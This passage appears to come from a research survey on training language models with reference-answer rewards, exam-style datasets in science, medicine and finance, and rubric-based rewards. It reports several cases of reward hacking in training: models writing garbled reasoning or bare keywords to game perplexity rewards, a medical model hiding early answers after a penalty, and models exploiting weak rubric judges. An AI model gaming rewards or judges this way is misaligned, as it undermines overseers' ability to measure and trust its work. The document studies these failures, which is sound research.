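where ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The first term makes the reasoning more likely, and the second makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. (In practice, the first term uses the difference between R and the average for the other attempts at the same question.) R also multiplies the second term, which matters when the reasoning is bad. Suppose the model reasons its way to 7 apples and the reference is 6. Without the factor R, training would teach the model to write "6" after an argument for 7. With it, the update is close to zero, because "6" is an unlikely continuation.

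Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 61,000 questions from many fields. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a verifier model gave 65.9%. The model's score rose 10 points in mathematics and 6 in law, but law remained its weakest subject at 37.3%. The model also improved at mathematics in a separate run that used no mathematics questions.

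### Longer answers

VeriFree's training questions all had reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. Even if the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Rewards this small barely change the model, and one unexpected word can make them a hundred times smaller.

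Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, work with logarithms instead. Their method, JEPO, aims to maximize the logarithm of the total probability of the reference answer, which statisticians call the evidence. This cannot be computed exactly, because it averages over every possible piece of reasoning. But Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

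log [average over z of π(y* | x, z)] ≥ average over z of log π(y* | x, z)

The right-hand side is a lower bound that the training program can estimate from samples, and raising it pushes up the evidence. On a logarithmic scale, making a long proof ten times more likely adds the same amount whether its probability starts at one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

The bound is loose when attempts differ in quality. If two attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, the average of the logarithms is −3.0, while the logarithm of the average is −1.4, so the simple bound penalizes the model heavily for one bad attempt. JEPO's improved version averages the probabilities of several attempts before taking the logarithm. This version gets closer to the evidence as the number of attempts grows, and it performed better in the experiments.

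JEPO also trains the model directly on the reference answer, without VeriFree's factor R. Tang and colleagues found that this direct training needs a low weight for short answers, because otherwise the model memorizes them regardless of its reasoning. For proofs it needs a high weight, because the reasoning is usually only an outline and the model must also learn to write out the proof.

On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO roughly matched reinforcement learning with a rule-based checker. On a set where the checker could not handle at least 40% of the answers, JEPO improved more slowly than reinforcement learning when scored by the checker alone, but did slightly better when a judge model also reviewed the answers the checker had rejected. For full proofs, the only measure was the probability that the trained model assigned to the reference proofs, and JEPO beat plain imitation.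 Nobody graded proofs that the model wrote, so the result does not show that it became better at writing them.

RLPR uses the mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. Yu and colleagues give the example of three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55, so a single unexpected synonym lowers the reward much less. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so the model gets no reward for answers it could have guessed from the question. When Yu and colleagues used the product instead of the mean, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

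A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks when trained with RLPR, 52.6 with rule-based rewards, 52.0 with the verifier model from the earlier General-Reasoner project, and 49.4 with VeriFree, which Yu and colleagues reran. RLPR's lead over rule-based rewards is small, considering how poorly the rules separated right answers from wrong ones on general questions. The lead was larger with a Llama model, at 3.8 points.

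NOVER bases rewards only on how the attempts rank by the perplexity of the reference answer after each attempt's reasoning. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. For questions with one right answer, only the attempt with the lowest perplexity receives the reward, while for open-ended tasks every attempt receives a share based on its rank.

Models can also game this reward. In early versions, some wrote endless garbled reasoning, and others stopped reasoning and wrote only a keyword, such as the name of the subject. The final version calculates perplexity with a slowly updated copy of the model, adds a reward for reasoning that is shorter and better than in other attempts, and gives no reward to badly formatted outputs. Training then stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps.

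### What a reference answer cannot grade

*NOVER* also covers translation, emotional understanding and short stories that teach social skills to autistic children. On the stories, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 24% to 51%, compared with 38% for imitation. But Alibaba's standard version of the model, tuned to follow instructions, scored 68% without this training. Many different stories can be good, so a model can write an excellent one that doesn't make the reference story more likely.

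The bond question shows the same problem on a small scale. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| The model's reasoning | Probability of "reduces", "the", "money", "supply" | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and would use the reference's words | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Right, but would say "takes money out of circulation" | 0.10, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
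| Wrong, and would say "increases the money supply" | 0.01, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

Both rewards give the second attempt a score much closer to the wrong answer's than to the other right answer's. Taking the mean limits the effect of an odd synonym in a long answer, but here it also dilutes the effect of the one word that matters, because "the money supply" is easy to predict after "reduces". A model grader would probably accept the second attempt.

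When Tang and colleagues trained a model with a rule-based checker, its accuracy on new problems rose, but the reference answers did not become more likely. The checker accepts any equivalent expression, so the model could improve by giving correct answers in other forms. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to their mathematics data, which helped slightly. A program can generate such variants for a number, but nobody can list all the acceptable versions of an essay.

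A model grader accepts different wording, but it still checks whether an answer agrees with the reference, not how good the answer is. Su and colleagues instructed their grader to reject any answer that does not match the reference. This works for their exam questions, whose reference answers average about four words, but they caution that the high agreement between graders may not extend to long or complex answers. Yan and colleagues left proofs and open-ended questions out of VerifyBench.

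Law makes up about 9% of the ExamQA test questions, so RLVR with reference answers can cover some legal knowledge. Reference answers do not work for drafting a contract, because a good clause may look nothing like the reference clause. They also require someone to already know the answer, so a model that finds a better answer than the reference gets no reward for it.

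## Question sets with checkable answers in science, medicine and finance

Textbooks, exam papers and question-and-answer websites contain millions of questions with answers. Once a grader can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference answer, many of these questions can serve as RLVR tasks, including in subjects with few or no formal proofs or test suites. But questions written for exams and textbooks can differ greatly from the problems that scientists, doctors and financial analysts face at work.

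### From a textbook page to a training question

*MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) describes TextbookReasoning, a set of questions that language models extracted from 12,800 university textbooks. To illustrate the extraction, suppose a chemistry textbook asks, "Using the rate constant in Table 4.1, find how long it takes for three quarters of the hydrogen peroxide to decompose," and prints a short solution ending in "131 minutes".

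1. A program converts the page to text, and a language model copies out the question and its solution.
2. Another model rewrites the question so that it makes sense without the book. It replaces "the rate constant in Table 4.1" with the value, 0.0106 per minute, and fills in the missing reasoning: the half-life is ln 2 ÷ 0.0106, or 65.4 minutes, and the loss of three quarters takes two half-lives.
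3. If the book offered a choice of answers, the model removes the options and checks that only one answer is still possible. "Which of these reactions is first-order?" would fail, because without the options thousands of reactions qualify.
4. A model attempts the question several times. The pipeline drops it if every attempt succeeds, because it is too easy, or if every attempt fails, because the book may have a misprint such as "13.1 minutes".
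5. A search finds the most similar questions in well-known benchmarks. If one of them is a paraphrase, such as a question about the loss of 75% of a sample of H₂O₂, the pipeline drops the textbook version so that later test scores don't reward memory.

TextbookReasoning skips the third and fourth steps, which other projects use. It began with 945,683 question-and-answer pairs. Removing duplicates, defective pairs and benchmark questions left 651,840. The rewriting step matters most. A model that Fan and colleagues trained on pairs prepared without the rewriting step averaged 13% on their tests, compared with 58% for a model trained on the finished set.

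Mathematics makes up 65% of TextbookReasoning, even though its pipeline was aimed at science. More than 60% of the passages in mathematics books contained a usable question, compared with about 10% or less in other subjects. The 158 economics books yielded only 1,296 questions.

The fourth step, which removes questions that a model fails on every attempt, also removes good questions that are too hard for that model.

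### Questions from websites, textbooks and papers

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebInstruct-verified, one of the most widely used sets. Ma and colleagues started with about five million entries from sites such as StackExchange, went back to the original pages, and kept only questions that a person had answered there. A Gemini model picked out about a million with short, checkable answers. They then removed mathematics below university level and any question on which eight attempts all passed or all failed. About 230,000 questions remained, in fields including physics, chemistry, finance and the humanities.

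To grade attempts, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on Gemini's judgments. On 50,000 answers that Gemini had marked correct, a rule-based checker agreed with Gemini 22% of the time, and the small verifier agreed 79% of the time. The test doesn't show how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, because it included only answers marked correct. The reward also fell by up to 0.5 if an answer was much longer or shorter than the reference.

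Ma and colleagues trained models on the full set and on its mathematics questions alone:

| Model | Training questions | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 47.7% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| | Mathematics only | 56.9% | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| | All subjects | 58.9% | 34.2% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 53.3% | 30.7% | 37.0% |
| | Mathematics only | 64.8% | 35.6% | 48.6% |
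| | All subjects | 66.6% | 39.5% | 53.9% |

Training on the mathematics questions alone raised the smaller model's MMLU-Pro score by 9.2 points, compared with 11.2 for the full set. Questions from other fields mattered more on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. Mathematics alone raised the model's score on that test by 3.1 points, compared with 7.5 for the full set.

Part of these gains probably comes from learning to give answers in the required form. The starting models had only learned to predict text, and such models often fail to do this. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the same web questions. Before training, the model scored 17.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%. Ordinary GRPO raised its score to 36.2%. Because it started below chance, some of that increase must come from valid answers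 replacing unusable ones. A fairer comparison for the 7-billion-parameter General-Reasoner is Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same starting model, which scored 57.0% on MMLU-Pro, only 1.9 points lower.

Some projects have a model write new questions. For *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model read web documents that contain complex reasoning, wrote a question based on each, and supplied a reference answer if the document contained one. This produced 2.8 million questions, 82% of them with reference answers. But only 31% of the questions have a reference answer shorter than ten words. Most of the others have a longer summary or a set of clues, which is much harder to match against a model's answer.

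Yuan and colleagues tested the set by imitation, training a Llama model to reproduce written solutions. The model scored 45.4% on MMLU-Pro after training on 1.5 million examples from the set, compared with 34.3% after training on the same number of mathematics examples from another collection. Training on mathematics therefore carried over to other subjects much less than in Ma and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens general habits of reasoning while imitation teaches the content of the examples, but the two experiments also used different models and questions.

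Fan and colleagues combined TextbookReasoning with parts of NaturalReasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron-Science to make MegaScience, a set of 1.25 million questions. They too trained models by imitation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 61.0% over 14 tests, compared with 58.8% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The benefit depended on model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did 3 points worse than Alibaba's version, and a 30-billion-parameter model did 3 points better.

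Lu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *SCP-116K*, extracted problems and solutions from university-level science documents. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) filtered a 274,000-entry version of this dataset for reinforcement learning. It dropped entries without a solution in the source text and kept only problems for which DeepSeek-R1's answer matched that solution, which left 25,000 problems, or 9%.

*WildSci* (2026) draws its questions from research papers. About 60% of the questions concern causes, mechanisms, methods or concepts, and the other 40% require a calculation.

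### Wrong answer keys and leaked test questions

Even established sets contain wrong answers. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) had two language models re-examine SciKnowEval, a popular set of undergraduate multiple-choice questions. Of the 434 test questions, 12 needed a different answer and 21 were removed because the models could not settle on one, so nearly 8% were suspect. The errors were concentrated in physics, where 19 of 80 questions were removed, while no biology questions were. The training questions had far more errors than the test questions.

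The usual way to check an answer key is to see whether a model reaches the same answer, but this can be too lenient. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, describes accepting a key when a strong model matched it in any of several attempts. The first round confirmed about 80% of the keys, four more attempts confirmed another 8%, and sixteen more confirmed 4%. The remaining 8% are a mixture of wrong keys and very hard questions. Some of the late confirmations may be luck, since random guessing on a question with four options would match even a wrong key at least once in 16 tries about 99% of the time.

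In the mathematics experiments described earlier, Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell by only 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong. If science questions behave similarly, an 8% error rate does limited harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* offers some support, since it found in a small experiment with 250 GPQA questions that a model could still learn from corrupted rewards. But the corruption was random, which does less harm than wrong answer keys.

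Leaked test questions are harder to detect. Most projects search for long runs of identical words, which misses paraphrases. Yuan and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words and removed 0.026% of their questions. Fan and colleagues used a language model to look for paraphrases and removed about 6% of the public version of NaturalReasoning. Some of the difference arises because Fan and colleagues checked against 13 benchmarks and Yuan and colleagues against only four. In Nemotron-Science, the same search for paraphrases flagged 164,000 questions, more than a quarter of those left after removing duplicates.

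Removing the flagged questions affected scores less than one might expect from these numbers. The average score fell by 1.6 points for a model trained on SCP-116K and by less than half a point for one trained on Nemotron-Science. It rose slightly for one trained on NaturalReasoning.

### Rewards from chemistry software

Chemistry also has tasks that need no answer key. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) introduces ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that answers with molecules. It writes them in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO).

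A request for a molecule with the formula C₂H₆O has two right answers, ethanol and dimethyl ether, and a program can check either one by counting atoms. Larger formulas can have an enormous number of right answers. Measuring or calculating a molecule's properties is often much easier than designing a molecule that has them.

The training set had 640,730 problems of 18 kinds. (The conference version of *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* gives 577,790.) The checks vary in strictness:

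| Task | What grades the answer |
|---|---|
| Find a molecule with a given formula | A program counts the atoms and checks that the molecule is plausible |
| Predict the product of a reaction | Exact match with the recorded product |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble in water | A trained model predicts the solubility, and a program checks that required parts are unchanged |
| Propose a reaction that makes a target molecule | A catalog check that the ingredients are for sale, and a trained model that predicts the product |
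| Identify a molecule's toxicity, scent or effect on a receptor | Multiple choice, based on laboratory measurements |

More than a quarter of ether0's problems rely on a trained model's prediction, which can be wrong. The Molecular Transformer, which checks proposed reactions, predicted the right product for only 64.1% of a held-out set of reactions. During training, ether0 also learned to produce molecules that passed the exact checks but contained undesirable chemical groups, so the team filtered these out and later added a reward for molecule quality. The team fell back on multiple choice for properties that no program could predict accurately, and these questions made up about 2.5% of the problems.

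ether0 beat general-purpose models of early 2025 on every task with open answers, and it also beat four human contractors whose only aid was a drawing program. In predicting reactions, it reached 70% accuracy after training on 46,000 examples, while the Molecular Transformer needed nearly 480,000 to reach 64.1%. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that models learn more from open-answer tasks because these have many right answers, which leaves less to memorize.

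The next step would be to take rewards from real experiments. Kourabi and Patel report that the start-up Periodic Labs is building a laboratory for this purpose, where models test ideas in simulators before running physical experiments. A single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and may take days. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one question would cost $32,000, so experiments can supply far fewer rewards than software.

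### Medical exams and clinical conversations

Medicine has large stocks of exam questions. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) collected 192,000 multiple-choice questions from American licensing exams and Indian entrance exams. They removed short questions, questions that three small models all answered correctly, and questions without a single clear answer. GPT-4o rewrote the remaining questions, about 40,000, as open questions. One describes a 51-year-old man with breathlessness, an irregular heartbeat and an enlarged heart, and asks for the most likely cause.

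Removing the options from multiple-choice questions makes the reward much more informative. A model that knows the answer to 10% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest will be right 32.5% of the time, and more than two thirds of its rewards will go to lucky guesses.

Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model in two stages, using GPT-4o to compare its answers with the reference answers. The model first imitated successful reasoning on half of the questions, then practiced on the other half by reinforcement learning.

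| 8-billion-parameter model | MedQA (US licensing exam) | MMLU-Pro, health | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.7% | 52.7% | 55.4% |
| After imitation | 69.0% | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 58.7% | 63.9% |

Imitation raised the score mainly on MedQA, whose training set was part of the model's training data. Reinforcement learning contributed most of the gain on MMLU-Pro's health questions. But the training data also included 5,000 MMLU-Pro questions from other subjects, which may have made the test's format familiar.

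*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a simpler method. It kept the multiple-choice options and rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for choosing the right letter on 10,178 licensing-exam questions. On new questions from the same exam, the rewarded model did about as well as a model trained to imitate the answers, and on MMLU-Pro's health questions it scored about 8 points higher. The imitating model had learned to answer without reasoning, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from that of reasoning before answering.

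Training on multiple-choice questions also encouraged a shortcut. Partway through training, the Med-RLVR model began to state an answer at the start of its reasoning and then justify it. When Zhang and colleagues penalized this, the model still revealed the answer early, but in other ways. It never developed the habit of checking its own work that often appears in models trained on mathematics and code.

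Later work has improved on these scores, but they also depend on how many facts a model can recall. The method in *G3PO* (2026), which combines checkable rewards with preferences, had the highest score on three of four medical benchmarks, though it tied with a general-purpose Qwen model on one of the three. Among earlier medical models, AlphaMed did best, and HuatuoGPT-o1 was competitive on only one benchmark. Larger general models always beat smaller versions of the same models, which *G3PO* attributes to better recall.

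An exam question supplies all the relevant findings, while a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of prescribing, where the right drug may depend on whether someone first checked the patient's kidney function, allergies and other medicines. A model that names the right drug without checking would earn full marks from an answer matcher, but skipping those checks could harm the next patient. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) adds that multiple-choice medical tests measure recall and single-step reasoning, but not whether a model can reconcile contradictory evidence.

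HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, measures something closer to practice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical rubrics and tracked their HealthBench scores. With a weak judge model, the score rose about 6 points, to 29 out of 100, then fell by a quarter of that gain. With a stronger judge, it reached 32 and stayed there.

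HuatuoGPT-o1's average gain of 8.5 points on exam questions is not directly comparable to the other project's similar-sized gain, because the two projects used different scales, models and rewards. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their models on conversations, so their results don't show how much exam practice would help there. Projects on open-ended medical questions, such as *ConRub-Med* (2026), now train models directly on rubrics.

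### Company accounts, valuations and advice

Finance has a clearer division between what a program can grade and what it cannot. Listed companies publish detailed accounts, and many questions about those accounts have one right answer. If a company reports an operating profit of $480 million in 2024 and $540 million in 2025, its operating profit grew by 12.5%. A program can check that number, and a developer can generate thousands of similar questions by changing the company, the year or the ratio. The answer key comes from the accounts, so developers don't have to rely on answers from a website.

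Such questions can be ambiguous because companies sometimes restate last year's figures, tables may be in thousands or millions, and "profit" can mean several things. A good question specifies the document, the definition and the rounding. It then tests whether a model can find the right figures and combine them correctly, which is part of an analyst's work.

Deciding what the company is worth is another matter. A common formula, for a business whose cash flow grows at a steady rate forever, is

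value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require. With a cash flow of $100 million, a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3%, a company is worth $1.67 billion. With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, it is worth $2.5 billion, which is 50% more. A program can check the division, but competent analysts could defend either pair of assumptions. Using the current share price as the answer key would train the model to repeat the market's valuation, and using a future price would mean waiting for a result that also depends on luck.

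Whether an investment adviser should recommend shares depends on the client's debts and plans, and on how large a loss the client could bear. A program can check that a portfolio stays within a stated limit, but not whether the limit was right for that client.

Financial questions in general collections mostly come from courses and exams. The 7-billion-parameter General-Reasoner improved from 55% to 66% on MMLU-Pro's business questions and from 57% to 67% on economics. These gains show progress in coursework rather than in valuing companies. Kourabi and Patel report that models also practice doing taxes in simulated accounting software, which is closer to professional work. They also say that reinforcement learning can make small models reliable at extracting data from company filings, a task with checkable answers.

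### Exam scores and professional work

The three fields differ in how reliable their questions are and in how much of each field's work the questions leave out. TextbookReasoning allows a direct comparison of contamination because Fan and colleagues searched every subject for benchmark questions in the same way. The table uses economics in place of finance for this comparison.

| | Science | Medicine | Finance |
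|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | Nearly 8% of SciKnowEval's test questions were suspect, mostly in physics | Some exam questions have no single clear answer once the options are gone | A program can recompute answers from the accounts, but definitions and units cause mistakes |
| Textbook questions that matched a benchmark | 12% in physics, 15% in chemistry, 25% in biology | 25% | 25% in economics |
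| Multiple choice | All of SciKnowEval, about 2.5% of ether0's problems | The usual source, though some projects remove the options | Common in economics exams, unnecessary for questions about accounts |
| What the questions leave out | Choosing a problem and running experiments | Gathering information and talking with the patient | Choosing assumptions and understanding the client |

By comparison, only 4% of the questions in mathematics books matched a benchmark. Medicine's figure is high partly because the benchmarks contain many medical exam questions, which also makes it harder to find training questions that aren't already in the benchmarks.

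There is strong evidence that training on exam-style questions improves exam scores, including on exams and subjects left out of the training. Evidence of wider improvement is much weaker, and two results suggest that gains can be narrow even within one field. Fan and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different science sets. Training on Nemotron-Science, which they describe as entirely multiple choice, produced the best score on the medical licensing exam, 65%, compared with 56% for TextbookReasoning. But on SciBench, which requires calculations, the model trained on Nemotron-Science scored 23%, while the one trained on TextbookReasoning scored 44%.

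The ether0 model became very good at designing molecules, but Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) report in *ether0* that it did poorly on ChemBench, a standard chemistry test, and had trouble recalling the common names of compounds. It had also lost the ability to hold a conversation, which the model it started from could do.

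## Rewards from rubrics and how models exploit them

No reference answer covers all the good replies to a worried patient, but a doctor can list what a good reply should contain and avoid. A rubric is such a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes rubrics that score broad qualities on a scale from "atomic" rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Rewards usually come from yes-or-no criteria.

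### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a fever. A short rubric, invented here for illustration, might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help urgently | +5 |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | +3 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 |

A positive weight marks something the response should do, and a negative weight marks a fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, combines the marks as follows:

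R = [Σ w · g (over positive weights) + Σ |w| · (1 − g) (over negative weights)] ÷ Σ |w| (over all weights)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. A response that sends the parent to a doctor but mentions neither thermometers nor aspirin earns (5 + 0 + 4) ÷ 12 = 9/12. If it recommended aspirin, it would lose the 4 points for avoiding that fault and earn 5/12.

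HealthBench, the set of health conversations mentioned earlier, uses a different formula. It subtracts points for faults and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, so the same two responses score 5/8 and (5 − 4)/8 = 1/8. The choice of formula makes no difference to GRPO because, for a given prompt, one score is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant, and dividing by its standard deviation removes the multiple.

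A rubric also gives finer rewards than a pass-or-fail check. The three criteria above can produce eight different scores, so a group of attempts is less likely to tie and leave the model with nothing to learn. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) measured this while training a model to rewrite search queries at the investment company Vanguard. Rewards differed within 6.5% of groups when the reward was pass-or-fail, compared with 44% when it mixed a four-criterion rubric with a graded measure of the search results.

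### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the benchmark's questions to test the AI summaries in Google's search results. It graded 3,474 summaries, each against 2 to 48 criteria, with a median of 12. About 70% of the criteria described content to include, and the rest described content to avoid. Most criteria applied to only one conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria recurred across many.

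HealthBench also includes 60,896 grades from physicians, who marked whether responses met the consensus criteria. As a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these grades, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" marks that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met".) GPT-4.1 therefore matched the physicians' grades only approximately, even on criteria that physicians had agreed on.

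Expert time is the main cost. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes per rubric. At $100 an hour, each rubric would cost $29.50. OpenAI's o3 model wrote rubrics for about two cents each. At these rates, rubrics for 20,000 training prompts would cost $590,000 from clinicians and $400 from a model. A clinician's rubric still costs far less than the $200 to $2,000 that AI developers typically pay for a complete task, but the rubric is only part of a task. The clinicians found some judgments hard to turn into criteria, including how well a record captured a patient's emotions.

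Most training projects therefore have a model draft the rubrics. The drafting prompt in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) requires each criterion to be a clear yes-or-no question about one thing. Criteria must also be specific to the conversation and not overlap. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) has the model assign each criterion between −10 and +10 points, and reserves −8 and below for potentially life-threatening errors such as the wrong medication.

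People can check the drafts with a fraction of the effort it takes to write them. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each candidate, which is kept if it gets at least two votes. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a model drafts a rubric from a doctor's actual reply, physicians point out missing criteria and wrong weights, and a second model revises it. The revision also removes criteria that fit only that doctor's wording, because they would make the rubric work like a reference answer.

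Bansal and colleagues needed even less expert time. Their experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained each grade. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria for every query, then compared the judge's scores with the experts' grades before using the judge's scores for training.

Another approach is to learn rubrics from preferences. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model that writes rubrics and a judge that applies them to pairs of responses. The judge earns a reward when it picks the response marked as preferred in the data, and the rubric writer earns one when its rubric leads the judge to that choice. They train the two in turns because training both at once is unstable. Their system beat earlier ones by an average of 4.7% on tests of agreement with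 known preferences. It needs no expert-written criteria, but the quality of the preference data limits the quality of the rubrics.

### Rubrics as Rewards

The most influential test of rubric training was *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from Scale AI and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The team used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using 16 attempts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, as the judge.

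They compared two ways of using the rubric. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion and a formula adds up the weights. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The baselines included a judge that scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a judge that did the same but could see the reference answer, and one generic rubric for all prompts.

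The implicit version did best overall. Compared with scoring without a rubric or reference, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. The generic rubric did worse because it missed what mattered for particular prompts.

A further experiment shows where the gains came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians' rubrics were available, and tested on 1,000 others:

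| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, drafted without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, drafted from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric raised the judge's score 12 points above its unaided level, but a reference answer alone raised it 7.8 points. A rubric that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer did hardly better than the reference answer alone. Physicians' rubrics did no better than cheap ones drafted from good answers. The scarce resource in this experiment was therefore expert knowledge of a good answer, which a rubric made somewhat more useful.

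Some of the HealthBench gain may come from fitting answers to GPT-4o-mini's grading rather than improving them, because GPT-4o-mini graded both training and testing. The gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, since its questions are multiple choice.

### What a model learns from a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this possibility in May 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each domain, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. A panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded the responses but had no influence on training.

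When grading the untrained model's responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors favored the untrained model.

The main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it at one check but did not at the previous check, 25 training steps earlier.

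| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The high starting values can arise from the judge's ordinary errors, without any exploitation. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria and wrongly rejected about 7%. If a response truly meets 30% of its criteria, such a judge credits 23% rightly and 10% wrongly, so about three in ten credits are mistakes before training begins. The evidence of exploitation is the rise during training. By the end of the medical run, nearly two thirds of the apparent new progress was credited only by the weak judge.

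In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The HealthBench scores mentioned earlier confirm that quality suffered, since they fell back under the weak judge but not under the strong one.

The researchers collected all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge was fooled each time. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size:

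| Failure | Share | How it could happen with the feverish baby |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires urgent care *and* an explanation of why the baby's age matters. The response gives only the advice. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning against aspirin. The response says only to ask a doctor about medicines. |
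| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion requires the temperature at which a fever becomes urgent. The response discusses fevers in general. |

GPT-OSS-120B made about one seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. This suggests that the model being trained was producing more responses that came close to a criterion without meeting it, rather than finding stranger ways to exploit the rubric. The rule that every criterion should cover exactly one thing would address part of the problem, since 33% of all cases involved a response that missed one half of a two-part criterion.

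### Detecting the decline without another judge

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning sign that uses only the model in training. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in view:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
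2. Calculate how probable the model finds each response, as an average log-probability per token, with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same responses.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

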